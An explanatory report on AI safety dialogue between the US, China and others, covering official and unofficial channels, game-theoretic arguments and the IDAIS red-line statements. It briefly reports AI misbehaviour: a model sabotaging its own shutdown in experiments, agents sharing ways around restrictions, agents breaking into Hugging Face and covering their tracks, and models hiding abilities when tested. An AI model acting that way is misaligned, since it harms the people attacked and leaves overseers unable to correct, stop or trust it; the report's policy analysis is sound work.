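# Dialogue on AI safety between Western countries and China, Japan and India

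## Who talks to whom about AI safety?

In September 2026 the governments of the United States and China set up a standing dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI), which they announced under different names. *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a White House fact sheet on Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list of results from the visit, published by Xinhua, includes it as the seventh item and calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both documents give its purpose as exchanging views on the risks and benefits of the technology.

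Since September 2026, the Trump administration has used "super intelligence" as its official name for all AI, whereas researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. An American official who speaks of "SI" may therefore mean an ordinary chatbot. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to the new term. But Chinese state media continued to write "AI" in English in September and November.

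In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, as the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Talks about the dangers of AI had begun several years earlier. By the time of Brookings' *From Geneva*, an interview from mid-2026, R. David Edelman had taken part in an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. In November 2023 the British government brought 28 countries, including China, to Bletchley Park for the first in a series of international AI summits. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Little seems to have followed, since a Chinese scholar at Davos called for those talks to be revived in January 2026. European, Japanese and Indian officials meet their American and Chinese counterparts mostly at larger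 gatherings.

### What the talks are about

Most of the talks concern frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, summarise a contract and help plan a laboratory experiment, so nobody can list its dangers by looking at one product. A text about frontier models also covers different models each year, as more capable ones are released.

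AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI. Participants usually have three kinds of harm in mind.

Misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do damage, is the most familiar of the three risks. Edelman and his interviewer, Ryan Hass, discussed AI-enabled cyber and biological risks as worries that the two countries share. In an accident, nobody intends harm. For example, a software agent with access to a power company's controls might misread an instruction and shut down a substation, which the operators would then restart. Loss of control, which has the least precedent of the three, means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions.

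Countries can agree on a list of harms without agreeing on a definition of AI safety. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) found no global consensus on what AI safety is or how to measure it. Canada, the United States, Britain and the European Union had broadly similar approaches at the time, based on rights and levels of risk, while Chinese policy defined the risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security. Language adds to the difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", and a translator has to pick one.

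It is debatable how much the lack of a shared definition of AI safety hinders dialogue. Chinese delegations attended the first two AI summits despite it. Scientists from 30 countries, including China, Japan and Britain, contributed to the May 2024 interim international report on the safety of advanced AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, without settling on one definition.

### Official and unofficial talks

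Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, and the officials present speak for their states and can, in principle, commit them to something. Track 2 talks involve only non-officials, such as scientists, think-tank researchers, and retired diplomats and generals. Track 1.5 talks bring together outside experts and serving officials who attend in a private capacity. This lets officials try out ideas that their governments can later disown.

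The Geneva meeting of 14 May 2024 was Track 1. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the American officials came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese officials came from the foreign ministry, the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and that the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. If so, the problem was the choice of individuals, since the Chinese bodies represented appear to have plenty of technical knowledge.

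The AI talks were tied even more closely to trade in 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two governments discussed AI in September during consultations on economic and trade issues. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for a channel to report AI incidents at those pre-summit talks, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

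Unofficial contact takes many forms, some of which are barely dialogue. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to brief technical staff and other employees (Maxwell 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*). Other contact happens at conferences. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI. A month earlier at Davos, Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had asked for a return to government talks.

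Neither of them could commit the Chinese government to anything. Concordia AI's newsletter, which collected such statements in *China US launch AI dialogue*, notes that expert views are not official policy, though they help shape the debate inside China. Zhao's request came four months before Trump and Xi agreed to talk. It may have influenced them, but the timing is equally consistent with both governments acting for their own reasons.

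### What a meeting leaves behind

After most official meetings, each government publishes its own account, called a readout. Accounts of the same conversation can differ a good deal, as they did after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their third meeting that year. In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The readout attributes this statement only to Xi, and the statement does not mention armed forces. A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent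 says* (2026).

The two accounts are compatible. Xi may well have agreed to the military point at the meeting, and Chinese officials may have preferred a broader phrase in their published account. But when only one side reports a commitment, outsiders cannot tell how firmly the other side holds it.

A consensus statement avoids that problem because the participants in a meeting draft and sign one text together. It binds nobody, and most examples come from unofficial talks. In October 2025, a US–China dialogue on the digital economy and AI ended on the day Trump and Xi met in South Korea. In their agreed text, both delegations recognised that AI poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone" (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2026). This wording is more explicit than much of what governments put in readouts, but the delegates risked less by agreeing to it than governments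 would have.

Some statements contain red lines, which are behaviours or uses of AI that the parties say nobody must ever allow. An AI system copying itself without human approval would be an example. Western and Chinese scientists discussed red lines in Beijing in March 2024, and Chatham House cites their meeting as evidence that scientists can keep talking while their governments compete.

### What each party brings

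Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models that the public can use, so any promise about frontier AI is mainly a promise about what a few American firms will do. The Trump administration wants them to stay ahead. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) quotes this remark and notes that neither government agreed to slow anything down. The administration also wants to keep the dialogue narrow. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Bessent hoped the dialogue would lead to shared testing methods and a direct way to alert the other side to a serious incident, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*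 (The Straits Times, 2026).

Chinese companies are some months behind the American leaders in models, but the best open-weight models are Chinese. An open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, so anyone can download, run and alter it. This spreads Chinese AI far beyond China, including to American businesses. Maxwell reported in November 2026 that the Trump administration was considering disclosure rules for American businesses that use it. Bessent's much larger estimate of the Chinese lag, "probably many years", was about chips, not models.

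Open weights also affect safety because a company cannot recall the published copies after discovering a fault, whereas it can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. Most of the safeguards therefore have to come before release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) (roughly, "What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the Chinese and US governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

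Europe has fewer frontier developers but more AI regulation. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. This gives European regulators leverage over American and Chinese firms that few other governments have. European governments have also hosted much of the dialogue, including the first AI summit, in Britain, and the third, in Paris in February 2025.

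Britain founded one of the first AI safety institutes. These government-backed bodies study the risks of advanced models and run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The British and American institutes were renamed as politics changed, and are now the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Japan and India each have an AI Safety Institute. China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing research institutions.

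Japan contributed mainly through the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. As chair in 2023, the Japanese government started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. China and India are not G7 members, so the code began as an agreement among allies.

India is one of the largest markets for AI products, though its companies do not build frontier models. Its government also claims to speak for developing countries, and it hosted the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Chatham House had complained in 2024 that a handful of states, companies and prominent technologists still dominated the high-level meetings.

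### The main channels

The US–China channel gets most of the attention. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described AI as a major topic among world leaders that September, at the United Nations and then during Xi's visit to Washington. Two months later the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, scheduled a public discussion of the follow-up, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* The record is incomplete even for this channel, and it is unclear whether the next exchange, which the governments had set for November 2026, took place. On 24 November, Caixin still described it as scheduled for that month.

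The public record on Japan and India is thinner, consisting largely of summit declarations and G7 documents, with few accounts of who met whom or what they disagreed about. This could mean Japanese and Indian officials have few such conversations with their Chinese counterparts, or only that nobody writes them up.

| Channel | Participants | Track | Year begun | Recent meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
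| US–China talks on AI risk and safety | American and Chinese governments | 1 | 2024 | Geneva, May 2024 |
| US–China AI Dialogue ("SI Dialogue") | American and Chinese governments | 1 | 2026 | September 2026, during trade consultations |
| International AI summits | Governments, with companies and researchers | 1 | 2023 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
| International network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, including the US, UK, EU and Japan | 1 | 2024 | San Diego, December 2025 |
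| Hiroshima AI Process | G7 governments and supporting countries | 1 | 2023 | Tokyo, February 2025 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN member states | 1 | 2025 | Geneva, July 2026 |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Western and Chinese scientists | 2 | 2023 | Shanghai, July 2025 |
| US–China dialogue on the digital economy and AI | American and Chinese non-officials | 2 | By 2025 | October 2025 |

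## Why would rival countries discuss AI safety?

The United States and China are competing over the same technology they have agreed to discuss. In Beijing on 15 May 2026, Bret Baier of Fox News asked Trump whether the two countries might agree on guardrails for AI. Trump answered that they were competing, so "it really doesn't work that way too much", but added that he did want some guardrails (Senate Democrats, *Bret Baier Interviews Donald Trump in Beijing for Fox News*, 2026). Two weeks later Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said he wanted both guardrails and an American advantage, and called this a "competing tension" (Mitchell, *Hegseth*, 2026).

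People who favour talks between rival countries usually give three reasons: some harms from AI cross borders, an accident may look like an attack, and each side may cut back on safety because it expects the other to.

### Harms that cross borders

A country cannot protect itself from models developed abroad by regulating only its own AI industry. For example, if a criminal group used a Chinese open-weight model to attack American hospitals, US rules for US companies would not stop it. The American government therefore has an interest in how Chinese developers test their models before release, and the Chinese government likewise has an interest in how well American companies guard theirs.

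Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, ranks cyberattacks and biological misuse first among the risks. Xiao (2026) notes in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that small groups or even individuals might gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. Bessent made a similar point in May, when he said that a US–China protocol should keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) points out that this focus suited both governments because it moved the conversation away from their own military rivalry and towards a shared threat.

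Anthropic's Mythos model, which showed unprecedented hacking abilities in April 2026, made the threat more concrete. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, host Jordan Schneider said that if Chinese labs are nine months behind, one of them will have a similar model in nine months. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, added that Chinese labs test for such dangers much less thoroughly than American labs. Better Chinese testing would protect Americans, even if the US government got nothing else from the talks.

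The argument is weaker if Beijing does not fear these groups much. Sheehan suspected that Chinese officials worry less than Americans about foreign terrorists. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House China official, called this "a bad take", arguing that the Communist Party plans for the worst in everything. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden, is closer to Sheehan. He argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing's main fear is falling further behind the United States. If he is right, China has an interest in stopping misuse but may not give up much for it.

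### Accidents that look like attacks

Rival countries have reason to discuss AI safety because one could mistake the other's AI accident for an attack. If an AI system malfunctioned and damaged a computer network in another country, the government there would see the damage before it knew the cause. Because the system acts quickly, officials would have little time to investigate. If they already suspected the other country, they might assume it meant to do harm and retaliate. Xiao warns in *Beyond the AI Race* that low trust makes this kind of mistake more likely.

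Such accidents have already happened. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) reports that in the spring of 2026, agents built by OpenAI posted about 18,000 messages on a defunct German software wiki, sharing ways around their restrictions. Later, nearly 700 of the company's agents coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and then covered their tracks.

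Neither incident involved China. But if those agents had broken into a Chinese bank, investigators would have found American software, a coordinated intrusion and an effort to hide it. They would expect to find the same things after an American intelligence operation.

Xiao also sees the Hugging Face case as evidence for cooperation, because an open Chinese model helped contain the intrusion. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team turned to the Chinese model after safeguards on closed American models blocked its defensive work, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The case seems to be weaker evidence than Xiao suggests, because using an open model doesn't require two governments to talk.

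A warning channel would let one government tell the other that an incident was an accident, but a government that had ordered an attack would say the same thing. Listeners can judge the explanation better if they already know how AI systems fail, who operates them and whether earlier warnings were honest. This is a reason to meet before a crisis. Xiao proposes joint or parallel exercises in which officials practise dealing with system failures and misunderstandings.

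### Cutting safety because the other side might

A simple game shows how expectations alone can produce a race. Two countries each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or to be cautious, which means testing models thoroughly and delaying release when tests go badly. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
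| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A country that races alone gains a lead but also runs a greater risk of disaster at home, so it gets only 3. The cautious country falls behind and gets nothing.

Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will be cautious. Caution then gives A an average of 4*p*, and racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Caution is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above 2/3.

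If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will be cautious, the expected value of caution is 2 and that of racing is 2.5. A therefore races, although it would prefer that both were cautious. If B reasons the same way, both race and get 2 each. If A's experts then learn how B tests its models, and A raises its estimate to 80%, the expected value of caution rises to 3.2 and that of racing to 2.8. A then becomes cautious because of what it has learned, without a treaty or a penalty.

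In real life a government also has to guess what the other side wants. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two players who each almost certainly prefer that neither acquires new weapons, but who each have a small chance of wanting them whatever the other does. Under some conditions this small chance is enough to make an arms race certain. The most nervous players arm in case they face an aggressor, somewhat calmer players arm because they might face a nervous one, and so on. If the players can talk first and aggressors are rare enough, the model has an equilibrium in which the chance of an arms race is close to zero, even though talking requires no sacrifice and binds neither player.

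If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing gives A an average of 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, while caution still gives 4*p*. Caution would be better only if *p* were above 2, but a probability can't exceed 1. Even if A is certain that B will be cautious, A gets 5 by racing and only 4 by being cautious. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both were cautious.

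This second version is a prisoner's dilemma. Talk without enforcement fails here because each side does best by breaking its promise when the other means to keep its own. Enforcement could help by reducing the reward for racing alone. An expected penalty of 2 would bring that reward back down to 3 and restore the first game. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty for each one caught would have to be 4.

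Trump's remark to Fox News makes most sense in the second game. Researchers disagree about which game is closer to reality:

- *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always loses ground. This formula gives no weight to accidents, so the conclusion is not surprising.
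- *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that racing to build superintelligence is so dangerous for the racer that both countries would prefer to cooperate if they could trust each other. This is the first game, which game theorists call a trust dilemma or stag hunt.
- *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that advocates of racing have described a prisoner's dilemma, but disputes their payoffs. It argues that they may overestimate the benefits of racing, which also makes opponents more likely to race.
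- *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, uses the prisoner's dilemma for races in capability and the stag hunt for the adoption of safe practices.

The last division is plausible. Two governments could gain from comparing safety tests even while neither would slow down for the other.

Much depends on what leaders believe about the payoffs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. If scientists persuaded both governments that the winner might lose control of its own system, racing alone would become less attractive. Talks could therefore help in the second game too, but only by changing what leaders expect to gain from winning.

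### The Chinese case against racing

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao makes a similar argument without the algebra. She finds three faults with the idea of a race. It leaves out how much the two countries' industries share, from supply chains to open-source software. It puts speed first, so people disclose less and postpone work on risks. And it encourages each government to interpret the other's precautions as hostile moves. In the game, this last effect lowers *p*, so describing AI development as a race can make a race more likely.

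Some Americans also dislike the race metaphor. A commentary in Lawfare notes that AI has no finish line comparable to planting a flag on the Moon in the space race. But one country can still be ahead of the others, and its lead may bring large military and economic advantages.

Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes a paradox in *Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026): the harder each country tries to secure itself through technological advantage, the more insecure both may become, unless they have shared guardrails. This is an example of what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures frighten another into taking its own.

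Cai wants cooperation to be reciprocal, limited to high-risk issues and open to developing countries. Cai says China could exchange testing methods and incident reports with the United States, but could not accept American test results as an international standard. Safety evaluation also should not become a pretext for intrusive audits of model weights or training data. These conditions fit the first game well because such exchanges might build confidence, but an agreement in the second game would need checks that Cai may be unwilling to accept.

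In September, Xiao criticized the United States for asking for talks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat, and Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda of its own. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) suggests starting talks with misuse by non-state groups and designated emergency contacts.

### What talks reveal

Former American officials give a less idealistic reason for dialogue, which is that it helps the United States learn about China. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said dialogue shows where Chinese AI is going and where it has succeeded and failed. Chu said it also helps the United States understand Chinese vulnerabilities and perhaps exploit them.

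This argument is probably the easiest to make in Washington because it doesn't require anyone to trust Beijing. But Chinese officials can read it too, and if they think the Americans are using the talks to look for weaknesses, they will send people who know little or who won't say much.

Learning about a rival's capabilities could make a race safer or more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* models a race in which states trade safety for speed. It finds that they compete less when they discover a wide gap in capabilities, but may compete harder when they discover they are close. Discussing safety practices might therefore calm a race that discussing model performance would make worse.

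### Objections to talking

**Talks can reveal useful knowledge to a rival.** Sheehan, who favours technical exchanges, admits that learning to test a model for a dangerous ability may help someone build a model that has it. He would share only fairly general information about testing methods, which seems a reasonable precaution for ordinary talks.

Verified limits on AI would create a harder problem. To confirm that a training run had stayed under an agreed size, monitors might want to know how many chips a data centre has and how heavily it uses them. Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative* that the same data could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. Daley proposes monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from other secrets and lets the inspected country audit what leaves the building, but acknowledges that whether this would work against a determined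 state is conjecture.

The benefits of sharing discoveries with a rival may sometimes outweigh the drawbacks. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which a country that is behind agrees not to pursue one risky technology, and the leader gives it other technical discoveries in return. But when the rewards of being first are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small.

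**Talks can give the country that is behind time to catch up.** Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China trails in both models and hardware, so it gains if everyone else slows down. They say American companies would obey a treaty because US courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms control agreements. They recommend developing AI as fast as possible and denying China the chips and tools it needs.

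Countries can talk about AI safety without slowing down. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and voluntary norms but rejects binding commitments. This position meets the objection about slowing down, but it gives up the enforcement that the second game requires.

Dodge and Hochberg are less convincing when they treat speed as a safety issue. They cite a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in seven of 100 runs with one. If models behave like this outside experiments, a country that cheats to go faster also endangers itself. But a government might not believe that, so cheating would remain a serious risk.

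**Countries can use AI safety talks to seek concessions on other issues.** McGuire says that Chinese diplomats used the 2024 Geneva talks to complain about American chip controls. The Fudan researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test" of sincerity on both sides, and Xiao recommends against new sanctions just before a meeting. An American sceptic could fairly conclude that Beijing wants concessions in exchange for talking. Chinese sceptics can likewise point to Bessent, who said in May that the United States would put American values into AI practices and "roll those out to the world".

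Brookings recommends excluding export controls, open-source policy and access to American models from the talks. This is sensible but hard to do when trade negotiators run the talks, as they did in September. McGuire also wants talks to cover only safety, and would tighten export controls at the same time. He estimates that tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24 and make China more willing to bargain seriously. They could also convince Beijing that Washington intends to win no matter what, which in the first game would be a reason to race.

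**Talks can create false assurance.** The Washington Examiner's *No to an AI armistice with China* argues that officials become attached to a process and reluctant to admit that it has failed, as happened with Soviet arms control. Governments can partly guard against this by keeping up their own testing and defences whatever the other side promises, but politicians will still dislike announcing a failure.

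Too much suspicion can also leave a country worse off. Suppose that in the first game the true chance of B being cautious is 50%, but friendly meetings have led A to believe it is 80%. A chooses caution and does 0.5 worse on average than if it had raced. If the true chance is 80% and A believes it is 50%, A races and does 0.4 worse on average than if it had been cautious.

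## What have scientists and former officials agreed in unofficial talks?

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), scientists from China and Western countries have signed five joint statements since 2023. Four computer scientists started the series: Yoshua Bengio; Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing; Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu; and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the meetings, says on its page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* that it takes no money from companies that develop AI.

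Former defence officials, retired military officers and biosecurity experts hold separate talks. They have agreed on less than the scientists have, but some of their agreements are more precise.

### Five statements by scientists

The first meeting took place on 18–20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, reported that more than 20 experts came and that some of them signed a statement. They published it on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the full text, which has 19 signatories. The signatories wanted governments to register models above a certain capability level, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. They also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI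 research budgets on safety.

The Oxford group proposed red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of an AI system and all its copies, but didn't say what the lines should be. In March 2024 a second meeting, in Beijing, produced a list. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist;
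- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

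The Beijing signatories agreed that developers should have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, and that countries should get access to global markets only if their AI rules passed an international audit. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research both signed, so the list had some support inside Chinese companies that build large models.

The participants turned to enforcement in Venice in September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals, including emergency agreements under which national AI safety authorities would register models, report incidents and agree in advance how to respond if something went badly wrong.

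Another proposal is a system for checking models before release. Regulators would set early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability that suggest a model may be close to a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing. Developers of models above them would have to write a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the model is safe. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims, and a government could forbid further training until outside experts had approved the safety case.

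The last Venice proposal is for research into verification, so that one country could eventually check another's claims about safety. This is the most important of the three for rivals, because a government that doesn't trust another's regulator has little reason to rely on that regulator's audits. It is also the furthest from being ready, because researchers would still have to develop the methods the signatories described, such as mechanisms built into AI chips.

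In Shanghai in July 2025, participants discussed misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The signatories wrote that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them, whereas the Oxford signatories had warned about what future systems might do. The Shanghai signatories asked for red lines that outsiders could verify, an international body to coordinate the checking, and systems designed to be safe from the start.

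The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, was mainly about people misusing AI. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the meeting's statement in English and Chinese in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) (on preventing widespread harm from AI-driven attacks). The signatories predicted that, if trends continued, people or groups with minimal capacity would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

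On cyberattacks, they mainly proposed capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They wanted a legal agreement on this because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. Developers would first give a dangerous model to trusted defenders, who could fix weaknesses before attackers got access.

For open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release, the London group recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. They admitted that this would only slow its spread. Somebody who had the removed data could presumably train the model on it, so the signatories asked governments to help secure the most worrying data on pathogens.

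The official Chinese translation of the London statement differs from the English. The English text refers to "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese refers to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These figures are rhetorical, so the mismatch probably doesn't matter much. A difference in the main recommendation matters slightly more. In the English version, states should commit to "prevention efforts", which a government could make on its own, whereas in the Chinese version they should commit to working together on prevention.

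The demands also changed over time. The Oxford and Beijing groups asked for a third of research spending to go to safety, the Venice group asked for safety funds that would grow to a "significant fraction" of that spending, and the London group gave no figure. The London text doesn't mention red lines, and loss of control appears only near the end, as a future danger. The scientists may have concentrated on cyberattacks because those had become the most urgent problem, or because they noticed that both governments preferred to talk about criminals and terrorists. The London statement is easier for governments to accept than the earlier ones, but it contains less about loss of control, which the first four meetings emphasised.

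### How the scientists write and sign a statement

In Beijing, participants spent the first day presenting research and discussing regulation, and finished with a consensus statement. The next day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account, describes the officials as enthusiastic but doesn't name them.

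The Venice participants followed the same order over three days, holding sessions on early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international governance before policymakers joined them to hear the proposals, according to the organisers' *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, was among the guests and also signed the statement. In London the participants drafted and signed their declaration within three days, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

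Two or three days is very little time to write a detailed policy document with people from several countries, so the organisers may well prepare a draft beforehand. But their accounts mention only the discussions. They publish the topics and the final text, but not who argued for what, so outsiders can't tell which proposals the group dropped to reach agreement or why some of the people at the Oxford meeting didn't sign.

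People sign these statements as individuals, so Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, did not commit Anthropic to anything when he signed the ones from Venice and Shanghai. The label "Track 2" suggests talks between non-officials, but an assistant chief executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator also signed the Venice statement.

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories from the first four meetings. None is affiliated with a Japanese or Indian institution, and the only signatories from Asian institutions outside China are two from Singapore. No signatory works at OpenAI or Google, two of the three companies with the strongest public models.

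India's absence is a missed opportunity for the organisers. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for people who run such meetings, recommends inviting participants from third countries so that Americans and Chinese are less likely to treat the event as a contest. But most countries with many AI experts are American allies, so Chinese participants might feel outnumbered. Apart from the United States and China, India was the only one of the ten countries that had produced the most AI research that the guide did not count as a clear American ally.

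### What would count as crossing a red line?

The Beijing rule on cyberattacks is harder to apply than it seems. It covers what a system is "able to" do, so if a company found in a sealed test that its model could break into a bank and empty the accounts without help, the model would already break the rule, even though nobody had lost any money. This makes sense as a precaution, since the company can act before anyone is harmed.

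But on that reading, developers may have crossed the line by April 2026. The London signatories wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. If a model can do this without a person directing it, it can probably also cause serious financial losses. The London group called this an imminent threat, but did not say that anyone had breached the Beijing rule or ask for the immediate shutdown that the Oxford group had wanted in such cases.

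The rule could instead apply only to attacks that have taken place. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would be an obvious candidate, but whether it counts depends on two terms that the Beijing text does not define, "autonomy" and "serious loss". The agents may not count as autonomous if a person gave them their original task, even if nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. A serious loss could mean a week of repair work or a bankruptcy.

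A regulator could make the rule workable by adding numbers. For example, a model might breach the rule if it takes control of a simulated company network in at least one of 20 attempts, with its safeguards off and no human help after the first instruction. An early-warning threshold could be completing half the steps of the attack. These numbers are arbitrary, but two laboratories using them would get comparable results.

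The developer can detect a breach most easily because it can turn off the safeguards, run the model thousands of times and read the logs. A government institute can do nearly as well if the developer gives it the same access. A victim sees the damage and may trace the intrusion, but might not be able to tell whether an AI system or a person carried it out. A foreign government usually knows least, unless the victim is in its own country.

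Open-weight models are an exception. An American laboratory can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it for breaches without asking permission, but a Chinese laboratory can't do the same with the leading American models, because their weights are secret. The Oxford group's remedy is harder to apply to open-weight models, because nobody can shut down every copy of a published model.

Any test can also fail if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The Beijing rule against deception is meant to prevent this. It also protects the other four rules, because a model that hides its abilities could break any of them unnoticed. The Venice signatories accepted that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, so they also wanted safety cases and monitoring after release.

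### Former officials on military AI

The scientists mostly leave armed forces out of their statements, but the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have discussed military AI since October 2019. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, headed the American team. Kahl said at an event recorded by Brookings (2025) that the two sides had held 11 rounds, in person and in third countries. By June 2026 they had held 14, or about two a year.

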